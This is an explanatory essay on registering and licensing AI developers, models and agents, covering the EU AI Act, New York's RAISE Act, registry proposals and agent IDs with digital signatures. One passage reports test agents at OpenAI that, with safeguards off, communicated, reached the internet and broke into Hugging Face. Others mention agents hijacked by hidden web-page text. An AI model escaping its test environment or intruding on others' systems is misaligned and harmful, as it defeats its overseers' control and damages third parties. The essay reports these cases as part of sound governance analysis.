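# Registering and Licensing AI Systems, Agents and Developers

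## What does it mean to register or license an AI system?

Registration laws require people who build or use AI to tell a public authority about themselves, a model or an agent before they operate an AI system. The authority records this information without judging safety. Licensing laws make it unlawful to carry out an activity without the authority's permission, which it grants only to applicants who meet set conditions and can revoke.

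Several governments have begun to legislate. New York will require large developers of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) to register by 1 January 2027. A state office has already opened registration, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). In November 2026 Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code. The bill would let a person register a code for software that acts on their behalf, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). China's first national standard for connecting agents gives them "digital ID cards", according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026).

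Supporters of registers and licences want to check each developer, model or agent before it operates. Their critics would rather change the incentives so that careless or dishonest conduct no longer benefits anyone or anything that is operating.

### From notification to licence

The legal instruments, roughly from least to most strict, are notification, registration, certification and licensing. They differ in what the authority learns, what it may refuse and what happens to someone who breaks the rule.

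Notification is the lightest requirement: a company that is already operating tells the authority that something has happened. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model (the "provider" in the Act) must notify the European Commission within two weeks once the model reaches a set level of capability, or once the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model has reached that level if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*). The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument (European Commission, *Article 52*). If it does, the model stays on the market but the developer takes on heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. The Commission can also impose these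 duties on its own initiative if a developer fails to notify it. No AI system needs a regulator's approval before it goes on the European market (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Registration makes the right to operate depend on having a current entry in a register. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide to how US states regulate jobs, describes the simplest form. A building contractor, for example, gives the state a name, an address and a description of services before starting work, but doesn't have to show any training. New York's rule for AI developers follows that pattern. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its large owners and three contact people,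 and the company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change. The section gives no ground for refusing a complete statement from a developer that pays its share of the administering office's costs. A company that files nothing, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty after a hearing of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is little to a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

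In certification, an examiner tests a system against a standard and states whether it passes. The authority may learn only the result. Under the AI Act, examiners known as notified bodies issue certificates for some high-risk systems. A certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, and four for AI in listed uses such as hiring, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*. If a system stops meeting the requirements and its maker does not fix it in time, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. It must also give reasons, and the European Commission's *Article 44* provides for an appeal.

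In occupational regulation, a certificate usually protects only a title. Someone without one may do the same work but may not use the word "certified". The economist Milton Friedman thought the usual arguments for licensing justified only certification. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) retells his argument, trained barbers can display their certificates and customers can decide for themselves. That seems right for haircuts, where the customer who chose the barber bears the result. The argument is weaker where the harm falls on a stranger who had no part in the choice, and an AI agent that does business on the open internet deals mostly with strangers.

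A licence goes further, since it is illegal to do the work without one. Applicants must supply the evidence that the conditions require, and the authority may refuse them. Nebraska has a four-part test, quoted by the National Governors Association, for when a licence suits an occupation. The work must be able to do the public enough harm to justify a licence, its practitioners must be highly independent and hard to supervise, its scope must be clear enough to distinguish it from other regulated work, and it must not consist mainly of things that anyone may do.

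AI agents clearly meet the condition on independence and, for some tasks, the one on harm. They fit the condition on scope poorly, because the same agent can shop, write code and read a lease. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts could not firmly place nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI in any of the AI Act's risk classes. A licensing scheme also needs a dedicated agency, rules on eligibility and standards for testing before release, which Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns could take years to set up.

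To tell whether a scheme is registration or licensing, it is more useful to ask whether the authority may refuse an applicant who has filled in the form correctly, and whether that applicant may then operate anyway, than to rely on the scheme's name. A "certified nurse aide" in the United States generally cannot work in a nursing facility without the certificate, so the National Governors Association treats it as closer to a licence. Pesticide makers "register" their products with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which can refuse them. The existence of a list doesn't distinguish the two either, since licensed doctors also appear on one.

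### A shopping agent and five possible entries

Lawmakers also have to choose what goes into the register. Suppose a large laboratory has trained a model, and a small firm builds a shopping agent on it and sells the agent by subscription. A café owner gives the agent her card number and tells it to buy 12 chairs for no more than $1,000. The agent orders 120 from a furniture dealer, who delivers them and expects payment.

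The laboratory is the developer. Its model is treated separately because one developer may release many models. The firm is the provider, the organisation that builds a model into a product and offers it to users. The running copy of the agent that took the café owner's order is an instance, which may last milliseconds or years. The café owner is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The dealer is a counterparty, who doesn't have to file anything but has the most use for the information the others file.

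| Entry | Who files it | What someone could learn from it after the bad order |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The laboratory | Which company trained the underlying model, and who owns that company |
| Model | The laboratory | What tests the laboratory ran, and whether it knew of a fault |
| Provider's product | The firm | Who sold the shopping agent, and for what purpose |
| Instance | The firm, each time a copy starts | Which copy placed the order, and whether it had caused trouble before |
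| Principal | The café owner | Who sent the agent, and so who probably gets the bill |

Existing rules cover these entries unevenly. New York registers the developer. The European Commission publishes a list of the general-purpose models in its heavier class. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, *Article 49 Registration* (2024) also requires a provider to enter itself and its system in an EU database before marketing the system. Shopping is not one of those uses, so the firm would probably file nothing. Even if it did, the filing would help the dealer little, because he needs to know who sent the system. The database records that a system exists and who provides it, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes.

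There are more proposals than rules for registering individual instances of AI systems. Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, has called for "birth certificates" for agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A birth registry would record an agent's origin and the person responsible for it when the agent is created. Under Estonia's bill, the code would belong to the principal, the person an agent acts for, and the authorities could look up who that is, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

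How much each party has to do depends on the instrument. Under a notification rule like the EU's, only the laboratory has to notify anyone, when its model crosses the threshold. Under registration, the laboratory would keep its own entry current, and a wider law could require the firm to register the shopping agent and every running copy, and the café owner to register herself. Under certification, the firm would send the agent to an examiner, who might test whether it keeps to a spending limit, and dealers could decide for themselves whether to sell to agents without the certificate. Under licensing, the firm could not offer the agent until an authority had approved it. The café owner might also need her own licence, as a driver needs one in addition to the car's registration.

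When the order goes wrong, the dealer first needs the café owner's name. She may reply that she asked for 12 chairs, not 120. The instance record then matters most, because someone has to reconstruct what her copy of the assistant did. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance of a digital assistant as roughly one user's chat session, and notes that two instances of the same system can behave differently because of the user's instructions, a malfunction or an attacker who has hijacked one of them. If hidden text on a web page hijacked her copy, other customers' orders should be normal, and the firm can show that. If every copy turns 12 into 120, the fault probably lies in the product or the model, and the café owner may have a claim against the firm.

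The identifiers now in common use are more limited. A user account only separates one customer's activity from another's. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an access token, the digital pass that software uses to access an online service, cannot link an agent's activity across different counterparties or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. If the agent had bought chairs from three dealers, they could not tell from their tokens that the same copy had visited all of them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests giving each agent a unique identifier that ties an action to its user, its developer and the organisation that runs it. This would link several rows of the table.

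A register of instances could gain an entry with every chat session, whereas New York's register will hold only a handful of companies. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) lists volume and evasion among the main practical problems of registration. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact real people, and would still let agents without an ID use services. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

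### Letting the state see, and letting courts find someone

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) distinguishes two purposes that a register can serve. The first is legibility, a term from the political scientist James Scott, which means that a state can see what exists and so can tax or regulate it. The second is accountability in court, where a person with a claim has to find someone who must answer it.

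Governments created many early registers to help them collect tax. People used land in overlapping ways that only their neighbours understood, so officials needed maps that showed each plot and who owed tax on it. Legal surnames also helped officials collect tax, and according to Hadfield, the Qin in China began to impose them in the 4th century BC, long before European rulers did. Land registers later helped owners borrow against their land, because lenders could check who held it.

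Company registers serve the courts more directly. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Model Registries* that a company must name an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf, so a claimant doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Vehicle registration does both jobs, since officials use a car's number to keep count of cars and to find the owner after a crash. Medieval guilds had a further motive for listing their members, because only those listed could practise the trade, and the ruler took a share of the proceeds. Stanford HAI worries that AI licences could similarly concentrate the market in a few well-resourced companies.

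The purpose of a register affects who should be able to read it. Hadfield would keep a register of frontier models confidential to government, because it is meant to inform officials about what laboratories are building. A register of agents would have to be public, or the dealer with an unpaid invoice for 120 chairs could not use it. Under New York's scheme, the office will publish the names of developers but withhold those of the contact people who answer inquiries from government bodies. The scheme therefore helps a regulator with a question about a laboratory's model, but does almost nothing for the dealer.

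The dealer's difficulty is fairly new. Hadfield notes that users of mid-2025 agents had to type in their own name and card details for every purchase, so a seller knew who was buying. Once the café owner gives the agent her card and leaves it to work alone for days, the dealer may see a payment without knowing who gave the order, or whether anyone did.

Hadfield would also legally require counterparties to check that an agent's registration is valid before they deal with it. The authority could then strike off an agent that broke the rules, and the agent would immediately lose most of its economic value because no law-abiding counterparty would deal with it. Registration would then work much like a licence, since an agent would have to follow the rules to stay registered, even if registering took only a form.

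## What would a register of AI models and developers contain?

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a register of them would be short and a government could request a lot of information in each entry. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a register four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. At the time, governments knew only what the companies had chosen to tell them about such models. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, also co-wrote the longer plan that McKernon and colleagues published in 2024, so the two proposals are not independent. Hadfield restated the original in 2026. The closest law to either plan is section 1428 of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires much less.

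### Who has to file

Under the 2023 proposal, developers would file only for their most advanced models. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model would not have to file, but it would have to check that the model was registered. The threshold would combine a model's capabilities with its size, measured in training compute or parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts). Hadfield and colleagues put the threshold slightly above GPT-4.

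Hadfield says the threshold marks the limit of the state's knowledge, and doesn't mean that every model above it is dangerous. In 2023, no official had any way to study a model larger than GPT-4. Leading scientists disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks the fear is ridiculous. A government that based registration on danger would have to settle this disagreement first, but it can immediately require registration of models it has no way to study. The register would therefore include harmless models that are new enough and might omit harmful ones that are familiar.

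McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into numbers. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads;
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running;
- its training took at least 10^23 operations and either drew mainly on data about a high-risk subject or produced a model shown to make harm in that subject easier.

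The high-risk subjects are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related technology, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy or improve itself. The first three thresholds exclude every model released before January 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had the largest training set that the plan cites, at 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, so the data threshold was about six times higher. The last condition has a different rationale from Hadfield's. It covers models trained with a thousandth of the compute because of what they might help someone do.

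New York also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, as IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, explains. That is ten times the EU's figure, so a developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the EU but would not be covered by New York's law. Section 1428 applies only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Smaller frontier developers don't register, but they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to EconoTimes.

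A revenue test excludes a laboratory that sells nothing, even if it has raised billions of dollars. Two New York legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright, introduced a second bill in October 2026 that would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes the change as a way to reach well-funded companies without public products.

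### The fields of the record

Hadfield would have each developer report the model's number of parameters, the compute used to train it, and the quantity, kind and sources of its training data. The developer would also describe the tests it has run for behaviour and safety, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. It would not hand over the model or the training data. No particular test is required, so a developer that had run none could presumably say so and still register.

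McKernon and colleagues keep nearly all of this and add fields on security, release and monitoring. New York's section names almost none of it.

| Field | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues | Section 1428 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Who is developing the model | Legal name and structure, tax or business number, address, emergency contact | Trading names, main office, New York offices, three contacts |
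| Owners | Not listed | Optional | Large owners |
| Size | Compute, data, parameters | The same, including compute for retraining and later training | Not listed |
| Training data | Kind and sources | Amount, type and origin | Not listed |
| Design | Training methods | Outline of the architecture, general facts about hardware | Not listed |
| Tests | Tests run, known capabilities and risks | Methods and results of tests, the model's functions | Not listed |
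| Security | Not listed | Standards that protect the model's key components | Not listed |
| Release | Not listed | Date, market status, how much of the model is open | Not listed |
| After release | Not listed | Summary of monitoring | Not listed |
| Updates | No interval given | Twice a year | Every two years, or sooner if facts change |

The field on openness matters because some developers publish a model's weights, the full set of its parameters, for anyone to download. A developer can cut off access to a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. An official who wants to act therefore has to know about an open release before it happens.

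A register of models also needs a rule for what counts as one model. OpenAI published GPT-3 as a group of eight models, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest, and by 2024 at least fifty models shared the name. McKernon and colleagues borrow a solution from drug regulation in the US, where a maker can register several strengths of one drug together. A developer could register a "family" of models and describe in full only the most capable version on each measure. A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded the previous best by about 20 per cent. If the first version took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a version that took 2.2 × 10^26 would need only its name on the register, while one that took 2.5 × 10^26 would need the full set of fields. Two years after the first registration, any new version would start a new family.

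Companies would then have a reason to put everything they make into one family. To discourage this, the plan holds every model in a family to the duties of the most capable one, so a small chatbot grouped with a model that can write cyberattacks would face the same duties as that model. The 20 per cent rule looks weaker to me than the family rule, since a developer can sometimes improve a model a great deal with little extra compute. For that case, the plan adds another trigger, a jump in the score on a test of dangerous capabilities, but it says that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist.

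### Before release or before training

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before the public gets access to it. Earlier registration would give officials more time, and it has precedents. US drug makers register a new drug before clinical trials, and pesticide makers register before they start manufacturing. But a developer halfway through training can't yet report the final compute or what the model can do, and many versions are never released. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could do harm before release, and leave earlier registration as a long-term aim.

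In July 2026 an unreleased model did harm. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of agents, most of them copies of an internal research model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). A register that began at public release would not have had to list that model.

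New York's law covers unreleased models somewhat better. Section 1428 applies to any company that develops a frontier model, even if the model is never released, but the register entry describes only the company. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a separate part of the Act requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. So the state will get the most useful information about unreleased models from these summaries rather than from the register.

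### Why the plans stop short of a licence

Neither plan would let an official reject a model because it seemed unsafe. McKernon and colleagues argue that licensing suits mature industries, where regulators know which precautions work and can enforce them with confidence. In 2024 the methods for testing models, securing laboratories and reporting incidents were immature. A licence would have forced companies to meet standards whose effects nobody understood, slowed the release of models and provoked the laboratories into fighting the scheme. A register is less of a burden on both sides, and it gives officials practice in reading technical filings before they have to base decisions on them.

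The plan also denies that registration is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. A company might reasonably doubt that, since the same document lists licensing, compulsory off-switches and limits on access as measures a register would make possible. Hadfield and colleagues more openly call registration a foundation for licences where the public later sees a need, for example for models that manage the power grid. A government could still adopt the register and go no further, since approval before release is a separate proposal with its own arguments.

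### What New York will collect

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The second version repealed and replaced the original article, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* records. The change was meant to align the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An office in the state's Department of Financial Services handles registration, and its online portal opened on 10 November 2026.

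The section's most detailed requirement is about ownership. New York State requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to list only those who own at least half. Many listed companies have no such owner and could leave that part of the form blank. This omits less information than it seems to, because federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5 per cent of a listed company to disclose their stakes.

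The developers also pay for the office. The department divides the office's costs, including indirect costs, proportionally among them, and a developer that doesn't pay its share breaks the same rule as one that doesn't file. The statute sets no fee, and because only a handful of companies are on the list, each may pay a noticeable share of the total.

The section bars unregistered developers but enforces the bar only financially, through a penalty of $1,000 a day plus whatever the developer owes the office. The state attorney general can seek larger penalties from a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as EconoTimes reports.

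The two plans propose harsher penalties than New York's. Hadfield and colleagues want substantial penalties for deceptive or inadequate filings, including, at a minimum, removal from the register, which would make it unlawful for customers to use the model. McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a percentage of annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $1 billion, a 1 per cent fine would be $10 million, which New York's daily penalty would take 27 years to reach.

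The office might be able to add questions about compute or testing to the register without a new statute. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make rules as broad. But a developer could argue in court that a section about owners and contacts doesn't authorize such questions.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Congress in 2025, has a narrower purpose. It would let people sue over harm from defective AI systems. Title IV would require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States to accept legal papers, so that an injured person could start a lawsuit without pursuing the company through a foreign court system. The entry would contain no information about how the model works, because it wouldn't be needed for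 that purpose.

### Ageing thresholds, unread filings and leaks

Any threshold based on compute goes out of date in two ways. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that just met the threshold in 2024, at 10^26 operations, could be matched in 2026 with a quarter of that compute, and the new model's developer would not have to file. Meanwhile, the leading companies spend more on each model, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models comes to include ordinary ones. A threshold set just above GPT-4 would by now cover many ordinary products.

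Hadfield always expected the threshold to change, and replies that if smaller models turn out to need regulation, a government with a register already has somewhere to begin. That is a fair answer if somebody has the power to change the threshold quickly, but New York wrote its number into the Act itself. The $1 billion test in the new bill would stay useful for longer in one respect, since it would cover even a company that sells nothing, but it would miss a developer that cheaply copies its rivals' methods. Compute, data and spending all measure what goes into a model. McKernon and colleagues propose adding tests of what a model can do, or using them instead, once these tests are good enough.

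The filings may also go unread. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor announced the New York office's first full-time hire only in September 2026. The attorney general's new AI unit was still recruiting in November. Unlike a list of owners and telephone numbers, which needs little analysis, the quarterly risk summaries need reviewers who can tell a careful assessment from a thin one.

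Hadfield sees the staff as much of the value of a register. Someone who reads every developer's filing can see things that no single developer can. If one company reports that its model helped novices through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and two others with similar models report no such test, an official can ask those two to run it. The official needs the fuller set of fields to do this, because New York's section has no place for test results.

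Even a diligent reader of a register depends on what the company wrote. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that much of what regulators know about AI risks still comes from voluntary disclosure or from employees who speak out. Outside researchers who looked into the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to company information. Under the October bill, state-licensed independent examiners would check developers' safety practices and risk assessments. Reliance on companies' own accounts seems to me the right complaint about a register on its own, because a false entry looks much like a true one until somebody compares it with the company's records.

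Hadfield and colleagues offer the partial reply that honest companies will file and those that refuse will draw attention to themselves. This adds little at the frontier, where the large developers are already well known. Officials will notice that an obscure developer is missing from the register only if they learn of it some other way, such as through a large purchase of chips.

Developers mainly worry that their secrets will leak. A rival could save months by learning how a competitor trained its model, and McKernon and colleagues warn that stolen methods could help a careless group build a dangerous model. The register they propose would also record security standards, which would interest a thief. Their plan limits the exposure by asking for outlines, leaving out any fact without a clear use, and keeping the register inside government with little outsourcing. Hadfield and colleagues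 objected to the draft EU law of 2023 because it would have put details of models in a public database. They wanted a secure office to hold the register, perhaps in the Department of Commerce, which already handles export controls. Hadfield compares this arrangement with tax, where officials see commercial details that the public doesn't.

The comparison with tax is reasonable, but outsiders can't correct a confidential filing that they can't read. New York's register contains little worth stealing, and developers publish their safety documents separately. They may black out trade secrets and security details in those documents if they describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years, according to Davis Polk. Narayan proposes that states share the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More experts would then read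 each report, but thieves could also steal it from more places.

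## How could an AI agent be registered when it is created?

A civil birth record usually gives a child's name, the date and place of birth and the parents' names. Hadfield notes that such records, like legal surnames, helped officials collect tax. People now use the record mainly to prove their age, parentage and often their nationality. It proves nothing about how they behave.

A birth record for an AI agent would give the time it started, the model and product it runs on, and its principal (the person or organization it acts for). If a café owner's agent ordered 120 chairs and the invoice went unpaid, the furniture dealer could use the record to find the owner. The record would not show how well the agent does its job.

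The comparison is weaker in other ways. Parents stop being responsible for a child who grows up, while a principal would remain responsible for an agent as long as it ran. Unlike a child, an agent can also be copied. Anyone who controls its software can make a thousand copies in an afternoon, and these copies cause most of the difficulty in designing a birth registry.

### From robots to running copies

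In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics that called for an EU-wide register of advanced robots. The register would cover only the categories of robot that needed it, and a new EU agency might run it. The Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider linking the register to compensation, so that anyone who dealt with a robot could use its registration number to look up the fund that would pay for damage. The American lawyer Curtis Karnow had proposed a similar "Turing Registry" for insured software agents in the 1990s.

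Under the resolution, a smart robot had to have at least some physical form, so officials could have counted the register's entries by counting machines. The Commission never proposed the register.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed IDs for AI systems. They compared these to aircraft tail numbers, which identify a particular plane, such as one Boeing 747, and let people look up its maintenance history. Each ID would include an identifier for one instance of a system and a set of attributes. They tentatively suggested that the attributes include a document describing the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that it came from or created.

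In one of their cases, a user's recommendation agent malfunctions, spams discussion forums and overloads websites. Each site can already block the agent by cancelling its access token, but the agent can continue on other sites. If every site sees the same ID, they can all report the agent to the company that runs it, and the company can shut it down, though this fails if the company ignores the reports.

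*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also co-written by Chan, adds the idea of identity binding, which means confirming who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent. The link need not be public, just as any driver can note down a car's number plate but only some authorities can match it to a name. The link can also help when several parties share responsibility, such as an employee who uses an agent, a manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both. However, an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps its first user immediately.

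By August 2026, Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, had told a conference in Tampa that the government needed a unified identity system for agents and didn't have one. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) described this as a need for digital birth certificates, though Cossa's quoted words are "a common identity system". He was concerned about access to the government's own networks. Security staff had been giving each user as little access as possible, but an agent that works alone needs a lot of it, and nobody can set its permissions without knowing which agent it is. His office planned to begin testing tools that autumn.

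An intelligence agency can refuse entry to any agent without an ID because it owns its networks, but nobody has that power on the open internet, where the dealer trades.

### A pseudonym and a profile

A workshop held in the same month produced a design for agents on the open internet. Twenty-five people from universities, AI laboratories, standards bodies, regulators and industry attended, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published the design. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where Leo Wu also works.

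Registration begins with a step called tethering. The café owner's agent signs up with an outside registry, which links it to her as its principal. The registry presumably has to confirm that she exists and has agreed to this, or a fraudster could tether an agent to a stranger.

The agent then receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which shows that it has a responsible principal without showing who that is. Like a number plate, the identifier means little by itself, but a dealer can send it to the registry and ask the registry to trace the agent. In existing login standards, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different identifier for the same user, so two websites cannot match their records. A registry that followed this practice would give each chair dealer a different identifier for the café owner's agent.

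Chan and colleagues warn that websites could use a lasting ID to track an agent from site to site, as they now track people with cookies, and that advertisers could try to influence what a person's agent buys. Separate identifiers help guard against this, but they also weaken the remedy for the spamming agent, because two forums that hold different identifiers cannot tell that the same agent is troubling them both. Only the registry can, so it would have to collect complaints as well as issue identifiers.

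The agent also files a profile with a registry in advance. Hadfield and colleagues expect the contents to vary by industry, but would make some fields standard:

- a "bill of materials", which lists the models the agent uses, the tests that they or the agent have been through, and the company that provides the agent;
- the identity of the principal;
- the agent's authorisation, meaning what it may do and who approved that;
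- other facts that the setting calls for, such as a short description of what the agent is trying to achieve.

The dealer chooses how much of this to check. For a $40 lamp paid for in advance, he might ignore identity altogether. For a larger order, he might confirm only that the identifier exists. For 120 chairs at $80 each, a total of $9,600, he might query the authorisation field. He would find that the café owner had set a limit of $1,000, and could refuse the order before delivery. This is more useful to him than being able to trace her afterwards, and he doesn't need her name to do it.

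If the dealer skips the check and the café owner doesn't pay, he needs her name. Under the design, a neutral third party can hold the name in escrow and disclose it only through due legal process, if the agent's actions caused harm. The dealer would take the identifier and the invoice to court, which could order the third party to release the name. This protects the café owner from curious sellers, but going to court can cost more than a small debt is worth. Before a big sale on credit, a cautious dealer would ask to see the principal field and refuse to sell to an agent that kept it hidden.

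Hadfield and colleagues would require agents to disclose more for riskier activities. People have to show ID to open a bank account but not to buy something with cash, and an agent might likewise have to disclose more before opening an account, renting AI chips or making biological materials. They also worry that people may increasingly have to prove to websites that they are not agents.

They argue that the design needs no new law or public body because existing and proposed technical standards already support most of its parts. Hadfield had been less hopeful about private registries in February, arguing that they can manage only the relations between their own members and between the parties to a transaction. If the café owner's agent overloads the website of a florist who has never joined any scheme, the florist may have nothing to take to court, because the agent had no duty to show her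 an identifier. A voluntary scheme would do much less for bystanders like her than for banks and large marketplaces, where it would probably work first because they can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't identify itself.

### What a signature proves

An attacker can easily copy an AI agent's identifier into a message, so the agent needs a way to show that the identifier belongs to it. The agent can do this with a digital signature, which uses a pair of very large numbers called keys. The agent's software keeps the private key secret, and the registry can publish the public key beside the agent's identifier.

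To sign an order, the software combines the text of the order with the private key and calculates a third number, the signature. The dealer's software then uses the public key to check the signature against the order. Without the private key, it should be practically impossible to produce a signature that passes. The check also fails if someone changes "12 chairs" to "120 chairs" on the way, because a signature is valid only for the exact text that was signed. The dealer can also send a random number for the agent to sign, so that a thief can't reuse an old signature.

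Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that an ID has to withstand. An attacker might alter the ID on its way to the dealer, which encrypted connections already guard against. An attacker might also invent an ID and claim that a trusted company issued it, which signatures already guard against. Finally, an attacker might attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To stop this, the system also has to bind the ID to each thing the agent produces, and existing standards for tracing the origin of images and text can help.

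Suppose all of this works and the order is still for 120 chairs. The signature is valid whether the café owner's agent made the mistake itself or was hijacked by hidden text on a web page, because the agent signs with its genuine key either way. The signature shows which key approved the order, but not whether the owner wanted the chairs, whether anyone had tampered with the agent's instructions, or whether the agent would do the same again. The padlock in a web browser has the same limit, since a fraudulent shop can hold a valid certificate for its own address.

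A signature also doesn't guarantee that a profile is accurate. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the system. A signed link to that document would have passed every check, but the reader would have found a description of an older model. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits of what IDs contain.

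Keys can also be stolen or lent. If an attacker's agent sends spam under the café owner's ID, she will look guilty, and she may not know enough about the system to show where it failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. An owner might also lend an ID to someone whom sellers would refuse, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. The risk to the owner's reputation would discourage some of this lending, but nobody can easily trace what happens to the goods.

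An agent's ID can still include some evidence about its conduct. Chan and colleagues imagine an outside examiner who searches the agent's recent history for planted instructions and adds a certificate to the ID if there are none. Many owners would dislike letting the examiner see everything the agent had done for them, so Chan and colleagues suggest testing the agent's behaviour instead. The spending limit in the profile is simpler than either check. It catches an order for $9,600 whether the cause was a fault, a hijacking or a typing error by the café owner.

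### Copies, helpers and mergers

Suppose the café owner's agent makes two copies of itself to bargain with three dealers at once. If all three use the same private key, nobody can tell from the signature which one ordered 120 chairs. If each copy has its own key, each needs its own entry in the register or some proof that it was copied from the registered agent.

Hadfield and colleagues say that an ID system has to cope with agents that split into different versions, produce identical copies or merge with one another, and should record this family history along with what each agent may do. They leave the rules open. Chan and colleagues had tentatively suggested some for companies that run agents for users:

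- A new conversation gets a new ID.
- A saved conversation that the user reopens keeps its old ID, because its history still affects how it behaves.
- If a user regenerates a reply and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID, with a link to the original.
- If several instances combine into one, the combination gets a new ID with links to its parts, which may go on running separately.
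- A model that a user has trained further gets a new system identifier, with a link to the earlier one.

A dealer who encounters a new branch can follow its link and learn that the original once placed a mistaken order. Because the links make the relevant history available either way, it matters less exactly where one instance ends and the next begins.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) discusses another philosophical test, under which two AI systems are identical at a given moment if they perform the same function and are equally trustworthy in the same respects. This could suit a regulator who wants one approval of a border-control system to cover every equivalent copy. It doesn't help the dealer, because two equally trustworthy copies of a shopping agent may belong to different people, and only one of those people owes him money.

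Users can break the links quite easily. Someone whose agent has a bad record can paste its old instructions into a new conversation, which gets a new ID with no record. A user can also write software that combines the answers of two instances, and the company that runs them will see only two ordinary customers. The company could compare all of a user's conversations for similarities, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive search may be justified only where the stakes are high.

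Even with honest users, the number of entries depends heavily on what the register counts. If a million people have five agents each, a register with one record per agent would hold 5 million records. If each agent then starts 100 helpers a day to search, compare prices and fill in forms, registering every helper would add 500 million records a day, or nearly 5,800 a second. In seven hours, these users alone would create more records than the number of people born worldwide in a year, which is about 130 million.

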